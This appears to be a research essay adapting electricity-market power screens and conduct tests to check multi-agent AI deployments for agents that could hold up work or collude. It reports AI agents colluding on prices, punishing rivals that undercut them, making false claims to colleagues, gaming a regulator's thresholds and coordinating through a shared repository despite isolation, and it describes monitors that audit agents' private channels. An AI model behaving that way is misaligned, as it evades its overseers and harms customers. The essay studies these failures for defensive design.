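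The department and RealPage settled in November 2025. RealPage accepted a three-year monitor and limits on its use of non-public data (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*, 2025). ProPublica reported that the company must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

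The proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, from July 2026, would bar the company from using software that trains on other landlords' non-public data or uses it to set rents. It would also bar the company from agreeing with a competitor on which product to use, but it would not limit how many landlords can use the same one. In Australia, where bids are already public, restricting only private data might do little to stop software from favouring its customers as a group.

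Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

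Some state cases continue. In July 2026, the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but could not bring claims on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District's jury trial. The settlements have changed how the software works, but they have not established in court that it caused landlords to collude.

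### A channel that 1,200 agents shared

Agents can also coordinate through a system they share when no common controller intends it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a software repository they all used, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The incident is evidence that a shared channel can make large-scale coordination possible, but not that scarcity gave any agent bargaining power, because the agents did not have to compete for space in the repository.

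## A pivotality screen for a multi-agent deployment

An organisation that runs AI agents could use the electricity regulators' test by removing an agent on paper and checking whether the others could still do the work. No published study appears to have run a pivotal supplier test, or calculated a residual supply index, on a system of AI agents, so the procedure below is a proposal by analogy. The arithmetic carries over directly, but nobody has yet shown that a low index predicts how AI agents behave.

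### What existing frameworks check

The simplest structural check is for single points of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises organisations to break a workflow into steps, find where one agent could hold up the whole system, and identify critical functions that only one agent can perform. This check would find a sole payment agent, but it would miss a pair of agents if the system could run without either one but not without both.

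The sequel, by Reid and colleagues, suggests several more checks. Organisations can audit which agents share a base model or training data, map how information moves between agents, link each agent to a named owner, and test the assembled system with some agents switched off. They can also set a maximum workload for each human reviewer, and slow the system down or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. Like the screen, that last check compares capacity with demand, but only for the reviewers who are present, so it does not show what would happen if two of them withdrew.

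Idowu and colleagues propose structural measures that make collusion harder to sustain, such as hiding agents' current choices from one another, delaying feedback, mixing models from different developers and regularly bringing in new agents. These measures affect whether a coalition can form and hold together, but they do not show what it could block. Two agents from different developers that have never exchanged a message can still be jointly pivotal.

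*Institutional AI* (2026) applies the HHI, a concentration index based on market shares, to simulated markets in which language-model agents compete. It uses the index to measure the results of the agents' behaviour, and this use is closer to a conduct test than a structural screen. The regret scores that Nakamura and colleagues calculated for colluding agents are also a conduct test.

The published work most similar to the screen is a study of permissions. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which groups of participants could cause each one. The participants included the main agent, any agents it started, AI reviewers and the human user. A group counted only if it needed all its members to cause the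 outcome.

The same data can show who could block an outcome, although the study did not use them that way. A participant is pivotal for an outcome if every group that can produce it includes that participant. When Codex was set to ask for approval, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed both the agent and the user, so the user could block any of those 279. In three of Gemini CLI's four modes, the system could achieve 552 outcomes. With an AI reviewer switched on, 541 of them needed the reviewer's approval, which made it pivotal for those outcomes. A reviewer prevents the main agent from doing harm alone, but it can also halt nearly all the work.

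The screen adds a measure of capacity, which Chen and colleagues did not include. Their framework treats a reviewer that can handle one request a day the same as one that can handle a thousand.

### Six steps

1. List the functions that the system must perform and the rate each must meet, such as checking 100 payments an hour, each within half an hour of its arrival.
2. For each function, record the agents, tools and channels it depends on, what each has permission to do, and how much each can handle.
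3. Group the agents that have a common controller, and treat each group as one supplier.
4. Remove one group at a time and calculate the residual supply index, using the required rate as demand.
5. Remove groups two and three at a time to find those that are jointly pivotal.
6. Repeat the calculation for the busiest hour and for times when an agent, tool or channel is out of service.

### A company that checks payments

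Suppose a company has to check 100 payments an hour before releasing them. It has four checking agents: A and B can each handle 45 payments an hour, and C and D can each handle 30, for a total capacity of 150.

| Checkers removed | Capacity left | Index |
|---|---|---|
| C or D | 120 | 1.2 |
| A or B | 105 | 1.05 |
| C and D | 90 | 0.9 |
| One of A and B, and one of C and D | 75 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 60 | 0.6 |

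No checker is pivotal, yet every pair is jointly pivotal. A search for single points of failure would find nothing wrong with this stage.

Suppose A and C run on the same model and the company treats them as one controller. Their combined index is 0.75, so they count as a single pivotal supplier. One faulty model update could then be enough to make payments fall behind, whereas previously two separate agents had to fail or refuse to work.

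Every checked payment then goes to a single release agent. Its index is 0 no matter how fast it works, because no payment can leave without it. The company would miss this bottleneck if it screened only the checking stage.

The results also change with the load and when a checker breaks down. At the end of the month, when 110 payments an hour arrive, the index without A falls to 0.95, so A and B each become pivotal. At night, when 20 payments an hour arrive, any one checker can do all the work. If D breaks down on an ordinary day, the other three can handle 120 payments an hour, and all three are pivotal, since removing A leaves 75 and removing C leaves 90.

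### What to count

Some functions are essential and others only improve the result. *PublicAgent* (2025) reports a test of this on a team of language-model agents that analyses public data. Removing the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses them often left the system unable to produce anything meaningful, while removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report only made the output worse. A company therefore has to decide what counts as acceptable work before it can say which agents are pivotal.

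Permission settings are an unreliable guide to what agents can do. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent cannot edit files normally, but Chen and colleagues found that it could still achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode because it could run shell commands. If an analyst overlooks a route like this, the screen makes other agents look more indispensable than they are. If an analyst counts a permission that doesn't actually work, the screen makes other agents look less indispensable than they are and may miss a bottleneck.

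Tools and channels belong on the list too. If all four checkers look up payees in the same database, which handles only 120 queries an hour, the stage can process 120 payments an hour instead of 150. The database has an index of 0.

The capacity of human reviewers is harder to measure, since a tired reviewer can approve requests much faster than anyone could read them. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Capacity could then be the highest rate of review at which they still catch nearly all the errors.

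Grouping agents takes the most judgement. An analyst can group them by owner, software provider, base model, or the agent that instructs them, and should report the results for each grouping separately. The Australian battery study supports grouping by software provider. Grouping by base model matters mainly for failures, because an outage at the model's provider stops every agent that uses the model.

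Using different models does not guarantee independence either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

When an agent starts other agents with the same permissions as its own, as in Codex, a permission map shows plenty of substitutes. If one instruction steers all these agents, they belong in one group, and most of them no longer count as substitutes.

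### Removing agents for real

A calculation on paper relies on estimated capacities, so a company should also switch agents off in a test copy of the system. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed agents, individually and in combination, from teams of four to six language-model agents. They measured how often the teams still succeeded on four sets of tasks, including business workflows and programming problems. In teams with an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and assembles the answer, most of the drop in success came from removing a few indispensable roles.

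Lu and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, in which a language model predicted what would happen without a given agent. On a set of planning tasks, its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. Most of these were the more dangerous kind of error, where the model predicted success but the real team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate. A company should therefore not rely on a language model to predict whether its system could manage without a particular agent.

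The researchers found that removing one agent at a time identified the key agents as well as testing many combinations did, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. That may hold for small teams of specialists, but the method would fail for the four payment checkers. Removing any one checker causes no loss, so each would appear unimportant, even though any two together can hold up payments.

The measured outcome also matters. Lu and colleagues counted successful tasks and did not test whether the remaining agents could keep up with a heavy workload. In a test copy that handles ten payments an hour, C alone would be sufficient, so the company has to run the test at the load it expects in practice.

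### Networks and maximum flow

The simple index assumes that any checker can take over another's work. This is often false, because the channels that carry work to agents have limited capacity. When it is false, the operator needs to calculate the maximum flow, which is the highest rate at which work can pass through the network without exceeding any limit.

The analyst draws the network from the point where work enters to the point where it leaves, and gives every channel a capacity. Agents have capacities too, so the analyst draws each one as a short link between an entrance and an exit. Standard software can then calculate the maximum flow. To screen a group, the analyst deletes its links and runs the calculation again:

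index = maximum flow without the group / required rate

Suppose payments reach the four checkers through two queues, each carrying up to 60 an hour. The first queue feeds A and C, and the second feeds B and D. With everything working, 120 payments an hour get through. Without A, C can process only 30 and the second queue still carries 60, so the maximum flow is 90 and the index is 0.9.

The simple index of 1.05 for A was too high because it included 15 payments an hour that B and D have time to check but their queue cannot deliver. Once the analyst counts the queues, A and B are pivotal, while C and D are not. Each queue is also pivotal, with an index of 0.6, even though a queue has no aims.

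The shortage is at the narrowest cut, which is the set of links with the smallest combined capacity that all the work has to cross. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow always equals the capacity of this cut. When A is missing, the cut consists of checker C and the second queue, with a combined capacity of 90. Making B faster would not help, because B is not part of that cut.

The calculation is more complicated for electricity because power spreads over every available path, whereas software can send a payment down whichever queue has room. Lin and Bitar suggest treating places on a power grid as a single location if the lines between them do not fill up. An analyst can likewise merge agents when the channels between them always have room, which leaves a smaller network with only the limits that matter.

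Plain maximum flow also treats all items of work alike. If a foreign payment takes a checker twice as long as a domestic one, the analyst needs a linear programme, a more general method that can give each kind of work its own processing time. The removal test stays the same.

### How many cases to run

A system with 50 separately controlled agents has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so screening every single agent, pair and triple requires 20,875 calculations. If each takes a hundredth of a second, the screen runs in about three and a half minutes. Testing every possible group would be impossible, because 50 agents can form more than a quadrillion of them.

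Several shortcuts reduce the work. Where agents are interchangeable, as in the simple checking stage, the analyst needs to remove only the largest two or three. In a network, the largest agents may not be the most important, so the analyst has to try every pair and triple, except triples that contain a jointly pivotal pair, since those must be jointly pivotal too. The analyst can also group agents by controller. If 50 agents have eight controllers, there are only 28 pairs and 56 triples of controllers to test.

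The list of triples also shows which pairs would become jointly pivotal if a third agent failed, because removing B and C while D is broken leaves the same capacity as removing B, C and D together.

Many current deployments are too simple to need this screen. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents with one another. In tightly controlled customer-service systems, often only one agent was active at a time. If each stage of a process has a single agent, every index is 0, and the screen adds nothing to a search for single points of failure. The screen becomes useful when several agents share a function and the system appears to have backups.

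### Votes and vetoes

Some agents have leverage because others need their approval. This power depends little on how many votes they could cast in an hour, so capacity is a poor measure of it. Voting researchers measure power with the Banzhaf index. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies the index to the International Monetary Fund, where member countries have different numbers of votes.

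The index starts from every group of voters that could pass a proposal. A voter is critical to a group if the group would lose without that voter. Counting the groups to which each voter is critical gives

Banzhaf share = number of groups to which this voter is critical / total of these numbers for all voters

Suppose agent A has two votes, agents B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three. The groups that can pass it are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all three groups. B is critical only to the first and C only to the second, because the full group still has three votes if one of them leaves. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so A has a Banzhaf share of 3/5 with half of the votes, and B and C have shares of 1/5 each.

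The removal test gives different information about the same agents. Removing A leaves only two votes, so A has a veto. Removing either B or C leaves three votes, but removing both leaves only two, so B and C are jointly pivotal.

An analyst needs both tests because the Banzhaf index does not distinguish the power to block from the power to act. If a proposal needed only two votes, A could pass it alone but could no longer block one that B and C supported. The Banzhaf shares would still be 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The first voting rule is dangerous if a company is worried about a hold-up, and the two-vote rule is dangerous if it is worried about an agent acting without permission.

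The index also gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each agent decided by tossing a coin. That is a poor assumption for agents that share a model and tend to vote alike. If B and C always vote together, they act as one voter with two votes, and their combined share rises from 2/5 to 1/2, equal to A's.

The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, measures how often each voter's arrival gives a group enough votes to win, across every order in which the voters could join. Under the three-vote rule, it gives A two-thirds of the power and B and C a sixth each. The IMF study prefers the Banzhaf index for organisations with a few large members and many small ones, because earlier research found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in such organisations.

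Exact calculation can be slow. Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, report that traditional methods become computationally demanding at about ten voters, and they trained neural networks to estimate the indices instead. But when each voter has a small whole number of votes, a program can count groups by their total votes without listing each group. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) gives a fast exact method for another common arrangement, where several AI classifiers label an item and the most popular label wins. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of classifiers and items.

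### How closely the analogy fits

**Capacity** carries over best to AI agents of the four quantities that an electricity screen uses. A limit enforced by software, such as a cap on queries or on the number of agents allowed to make payments, is as definite as the limit on a transmission line. An agent's speed is less definite, because it depends on the difficulty of the work and a company can often add copies within minutes. The test suits agents better than power stations in one respect, because an agent can withdraw all its capacity at once, while a station may take time to shut down.

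**Demand** is a looser match because most work can wait. If C and D withdraw for a ten-hour working day, A and B can check only 90 of the 100 payments that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 100 by evening. At night, when 20 payments arrive each hour, A and B can clear it in about an hour and a half. If payments can wait until then, C and D are not jointly pivotal. If each payment must go out within half an hour of arriving, the company starts to miss deadlines after about four and a half hours. The deadline therefore matters as much as the rate, and the same system can pass a daily screen but fail an hourly one.

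The term **owner** applies even more loosely to agents. Power stations have legal owners and rarely change hands, but developers can easily copy, modify or reset an agent, so a list of who controls what soon goes out of date. A company can at least keep such a list for its own agents, but this may be impossible on open networks. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, so a screen that treated each agent as independent would be badly wrong there.

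**Price** is the loosest match. If agents charge fees in a marketplace, an index below 1 means much the same as it does for electricity. Inside a company there is usually no price, and an agent with leverage might instead gain more computing time, easier tasks or less supervision, or it might gain nothing. The formula that links the residual supply index to a markup therefore has no equivalent for the payment checkers. An index of 0.75 means that A and C could together hold up a quarter of the payments, but it doesn't measure what they could get in return.

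No one has measured how far above 1 the index needs to be for AI agents. California's rule of thumb of 1.2 came from human companies selling electricity, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for software that checks payments. A company can treat a result below 1 as a fact about its system, but it has to choose its own safety margin above 1 until someone compares the index with the behaviour of real agents.

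## After a failed screen: tests of conduct, remedies and blind spots

In the company that checks payments, checkers C and D are jointly pivotal because A and B can handle only 90 of the 100 payments that arrive each hour. This follows from capacity alone and doesn't show how C and D behave. They may never have exchanged a message, and they may gain nothing from a delay. Their leverage may go unused, as with many pivotal suppliers in California.

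A failed screen shows the company where to look. To find out whether C and D are coordinating, the company must then test their conduct. It has an advantage over an electricity regulator because it can copy its agents and rerun the same day with one thing changed.

### Tests in a copy of the system

Suppose C and D both slow down to 4 payments an hour, so the four checkers can handle only 98 and a backlog starts to grow. The company copies the whole system, including the agents' memories and the waiting payments. It leaves one copy alone for comparison and changes one thing in each of the others:

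- **Remove C and D.** If A and B keep up with the payments, the screen overstated the pair's leverage.
- **Force C to work at full speed for an hour.** If D carries on as before, D is probably not enforcing the slowdown. If D starts passing C the hardest cases, and C ends up worse off than if it had stayed slow, D may be punishing C.
- **Cut the private channel between C and D.** If both speed up, they may have used the channel to arrange the slowdown. The company should give them a public channel of the same capacity, because they might also change their behaviour if they lost information that they need for their work.

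Idowu and colleagues recommend similar audits, in which an investigator replays past episodes under changed conditions and checks whether the coordination continues when communication is disrupted.

The forced deviation can reveal a difference that results alone would not show. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model to set prices against each of two scripted rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. The other often undercut the model, which learned to match the cuts. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit.

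Tran and Yu next copied each market and forced one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round. In the first pair, the other seller did not react, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the other seller matched the whole cut, and the seller that cut first lost money. Only the second pair was enforcing its high price, and it did so weakly, since cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its price.

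The distinction affects the remedy. If no seller punishes price cuts, making one seller try a lower price may be enough. If the others do punish them, that seller would soon learn to go back to the high price.

### What to compare the results with

An ordinary competitor also cuts its price when a rival does, so a reaction alone does not prove punishment. In the market that Tran and Yu used, a seller that cared only about its current profit would have matched about 36 per cent of a 10 per cent cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment. They also checked the test on agents whose behaviour they already knew. It should find no punishment in agents that care only about the current round and detect it in agents instructed to punish.

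For a team that shares a goal, Nakamura and colleagues use normal operation as the baseline, because even honest agents often miss the best possible result. Their method assumes the investigator already knows which agents belong to the coalition. A structural screen can help by listing groups to test.

Chance also produces differences between copies. When Tran and Yu ran two unaltered copies on their own servers with the same random seeds, the copies gave identical answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's commercial service, they did so in only 23 to 45 per cent. A company that uses models through such a service may need to repeat the test many times before it can attribute a difference to the change it made. It should also vary the size and length of the deviation, because a one-round test can miss agents that punish only large or lasting deviations.

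Reading what the agents write takes less effort but is less reliable. In the same study, some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, yet never retaliated. Written reasoning can also fail to reveal collusion, because an honest account of a pricing decision need not mention it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched the way it set prices, while it kept prices above the competitive level. A company can use written reasoning to help decide what to test, but it should base its verdict on what the agents do.

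### Adding capacity and using different models

The most direct remedy is to add spare capacity. If the company adds a fifth checker, E, that can handle 40 payments an hour, removing any two checkers still leaves capacity for at least 100. No pair is then jointly pivotal, although the trio of A, B and E still is.

The obvious objection is cost, since the company would pay for 190 checks an hour to process 100 payments. The extra capacity may also not help when a model fails. If E runs on the same model as A and C and that model fails, only B and D can still check payments, and they can check 75 an hour, the same as before the company bought E.

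Using models from different developers addresses that problem but may do little to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* scored collusion between two simulated firms on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any rules, pairs using the same model averaged 2.80 to 3.20, and pairs using models from different developers averaged 2.93 to 3.60.

A more radical mixture did work in another experiment, in which Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning algorithm. The two stayed near the competitive price and did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's inability to interpret the pricing patterns the language model used to try to establish cooperation. The payment company would find this hard to copy, because a simple pricing algorithm cannot check a payment. Using different language models is still worthwhile as protection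 against a shared failure.

### Fallback rules and checks on claims

Some agents have no substitute. All the payments pass through a single release agent, and the company may not want to give anyone else permission to release them. The company can instead limit what the agent gains from its position, as grid operators do when they replace a pivotal supplier's offer with an estimate of its cost. For example, a simple program could release any checked payment that the agent has held for more than 20 minutes without recording a reason.

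A fallback rule can be wrong in the same way as a capped offer. The agent may have held the payment because it suspected fraud, and anyone able to slow the agent down for 20 minutes could get a bad payment through. If the program sends late payments to a human instead, the human may become the bottleneck, because a reviewer who can handle 10 payments an hour can't keep up with the work of an agent that handles 100.

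High-leverage agents can also mislead others about what is scarce or who is available. The remedy is to check their claims against a record they cannot alter. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in their meeting-scheduling task, where dishonest agents claimed that a colleague was away. When every agent could see the colleague's real calendar, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none, although the dishonest agents sent about as many false messages. But no such record exists for a claim like "this payment looks suspicious", and whoever maintains the record gains leverage too.

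The same researchers also tested an audit of private messages. Two agents on the software team had instructions to collude. A monitor running the same model read their private channel and used the public board to report any coordination it found. In 40 paired runs, the colluders' average advantage over the other agents fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the audit helped, but by an uncertain amount.

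The monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even a harmless one, such as two honest agents dividing up the work to avoid duplication. The test used only agents with instructions to collude, so it does not show how often the monitor would flag innocent ones. The researchers also did not test either remedy on the hospital's resource provisioner, although they recommend closer monitoring of agents with that much leverage.

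### How a stronger line can raise costs

Adding capacity to a channel can backfire even when no supplier is pivotal. Lin and Bitar prove this for two places joined by one line. Their numerical example, scaled up here, has two towns that each need 100 MW. West has three producers with a cost of $20 per megawatt-hour, and East has ten with a cost of $23. Each producer can generate up to 102 MW.

With no line between the towns, each supplies itself. West's three producers can charge about $26.40, while competition among East's ten keeps the price there at about $23.30. Producing the power for both towns costs $4,300 an hour. The best use of a new 30 MW line would be to send power from West to East, because West's producers have lower costs. That would reduce the total to $4,210. But the operator sees the producers' offers, not their true costs, and East's offers are lower. The line therefore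 carries 30 MW from East to West, and the total rises to $4,390.

This happens when the gap in markups is larger than the gap in costs. Without the line, West's price is 1.32 times its cost and East's is 1.01 times its cost, so West's markup factor is about 1.30 times East's. East's cost is only 1.15 times West's. If East's cost were $29, or 1.45 times West's, power would flow in the right direction and the line would save money.

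The paradox concerns wasted resources rather than customers' bills. Under the paper's price formula, customers in the two towns together pay about $4,970 an hour without the line and $4,690 with it, because competition from East lowers the price in West. A regulator that wants to protect customers might still build the line.

A team of agents could reproduce this problem if a router assigns work based on the agents' own reports. Suppose three efficient agents exaggerate how busy they are, and the company widens the channel to a slower group. The router then sends more work to the slower agents, and the total computing cost rises. A router that measured each agent's speed directly would avoid this mistake.

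### Rules on conduct

Spare capacity and wider channels change what agents can do, while a rule on conduct only forbids or penalises some of it. Two experiments with pricing and production agents suggest that the effect of such a rule depends on how the company enforces it and which model it applies to.

*Institutional AI* simulated two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The researchers compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompts prohibited collusion, and firms subject to penalties. In the last group, a program watched the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension.

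| Result over 90 runs each | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition barely changed the score on average, but its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties reduced the score in all six combinations of models.

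The size of that reduction is harder to interpret. The program based its penalties partly on market concentration and specialisation, the two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Firms could therefore improve their score by learning what the program looked for, without competing harder. Total profits also fell by about 16 per cent, which suggests a real change, but the fines may account for some of that. The firms under penalties also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the information.

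*Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three interventions in a two-seller market. The regulator either logged what the agents did, asked an agent to revise its price once, or vetoed the price. Which worked best depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three, and in its private notes it described the regulator's limit as something to stay just under. A company would therefore have to test its rule on the model it uses, and again after each upgrade.

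Spare capacity does not depend on how a model interprets a rule, and it also makes some penalties possible. If the company suspends its only release agent, all payments stop, so the threat of suspension is hardly credible. In the two-firm market of *Institutional AI*, suspending one firm left the other with no competitor. Fines do not have this problem, but they work only on agents whose goals involve money, and a payment checker may have no earnings to lose.

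The same paper gives a condition for penalties to deter collusion:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

If collusion gains an agent $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25 per cent, the penalty has to be at least $400 to deter collusion. This assumes that the company never penalises honest agents. False alarms weaken deterrence as well as harming honest agents. If the company penalises honest agents 5 per cent of the time, colluding raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be at least $500.

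### What both stages can miss

**Adaptation.** Suppliers that know the rules can adjust to them. Grid operators in New York and New England check for excessive offers only when a structural measure passes a cutoff. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) compared offers just on either side of that cutoff. Some bidders lowered their highest offers by a few dollars when the check applied, apparently to avoid a penalty, but the study detected no effect on the market as a whole.

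They suspect that the limits are too loose, since an offer in New England can exceed its benchmark by as much as $100 before the operator steps in. The study does not show whether any supplier abused its position, or cover tacit collusion. An agent that learns the company investigates payments delayed by more than 30 minutes could similarly stay within the limit by holding each one for 29. Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits, so that agents cannot limit their good behavior to times when they expect scrutiny.

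**Copies.** A company can start or stop copies of an agent in minutes, so a morning screen may flag a shortage that is gone by noon. It may also miss one that appears at night, when the company shuts down copies to save money. Copying weakens penalties too, because a developer can slightly modify a suspended agent and relaunch it with a clean record.

**Unrecorded channels.** The screen and the channel test cover only the connections on the company's map. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents barred from talking may coordinate through the timing or order of their actions. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found another channel in their shared repository. If C and D stay slow after the company cuts their private channel, they may have another one, be colluding tacitly, or share a fault.

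**Coordination without a bottleneck.** Agents can also collude when buyers could easily do without any one of them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) shows that pricing agents with harmless-sounding instructions quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small changes to the wording of the instructions raised or lowered prices considerably, but a structural screen would have given the same result for every wording. A company should therefore run conduct tests on a random sample of the groups that pass the screen, as well as on those that fail.

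### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose a screen finds 200 jointly pivotal groups in a large deployment, and two of them are colluding. The company has a conduct test that catches 80 per cent of colluding groups and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 colluding groups and 9.9 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. If suspending an innocent group costs $1,000, suspending every flagged group is worthwhile only if each suspension of a colluding group saves more than about $6,200.

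The company could wait to act until a group has failed the test twice. If the errors are independent, it will then flag about 1.3 colluding groups and 0.5 innocent ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms will be correct. But it will miss 36 per cent of colluding groups, up from 20 per cent. The errors also may not be independent. If the test copy leaves out a legitimate reason for C and D to slow down, such as a batch of unusually difficult payments, they will fail every time even if they are not colluding.

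*Institutional AI* deliberately limits false alarms, even though this means missing some collusion in the early rounds. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Idowu and colleagues point out that too much caution about collusion can also do harm, because agents trying to avoid penalties may stop cooperating in useful ways. They add that for many new uses of AI, nobody yet knows what normal behaviour looks like.

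How much evidence a company needs depends on what it plans to do. Adding a shared record of facts or a spare checker doesn't accuse anyone, so a failed screen may be reason enough to add one. The company should wait for evidence from the conduct tests before it suspends an agent or imposes a fine, and a suspension also requires another agent that can take over the work.
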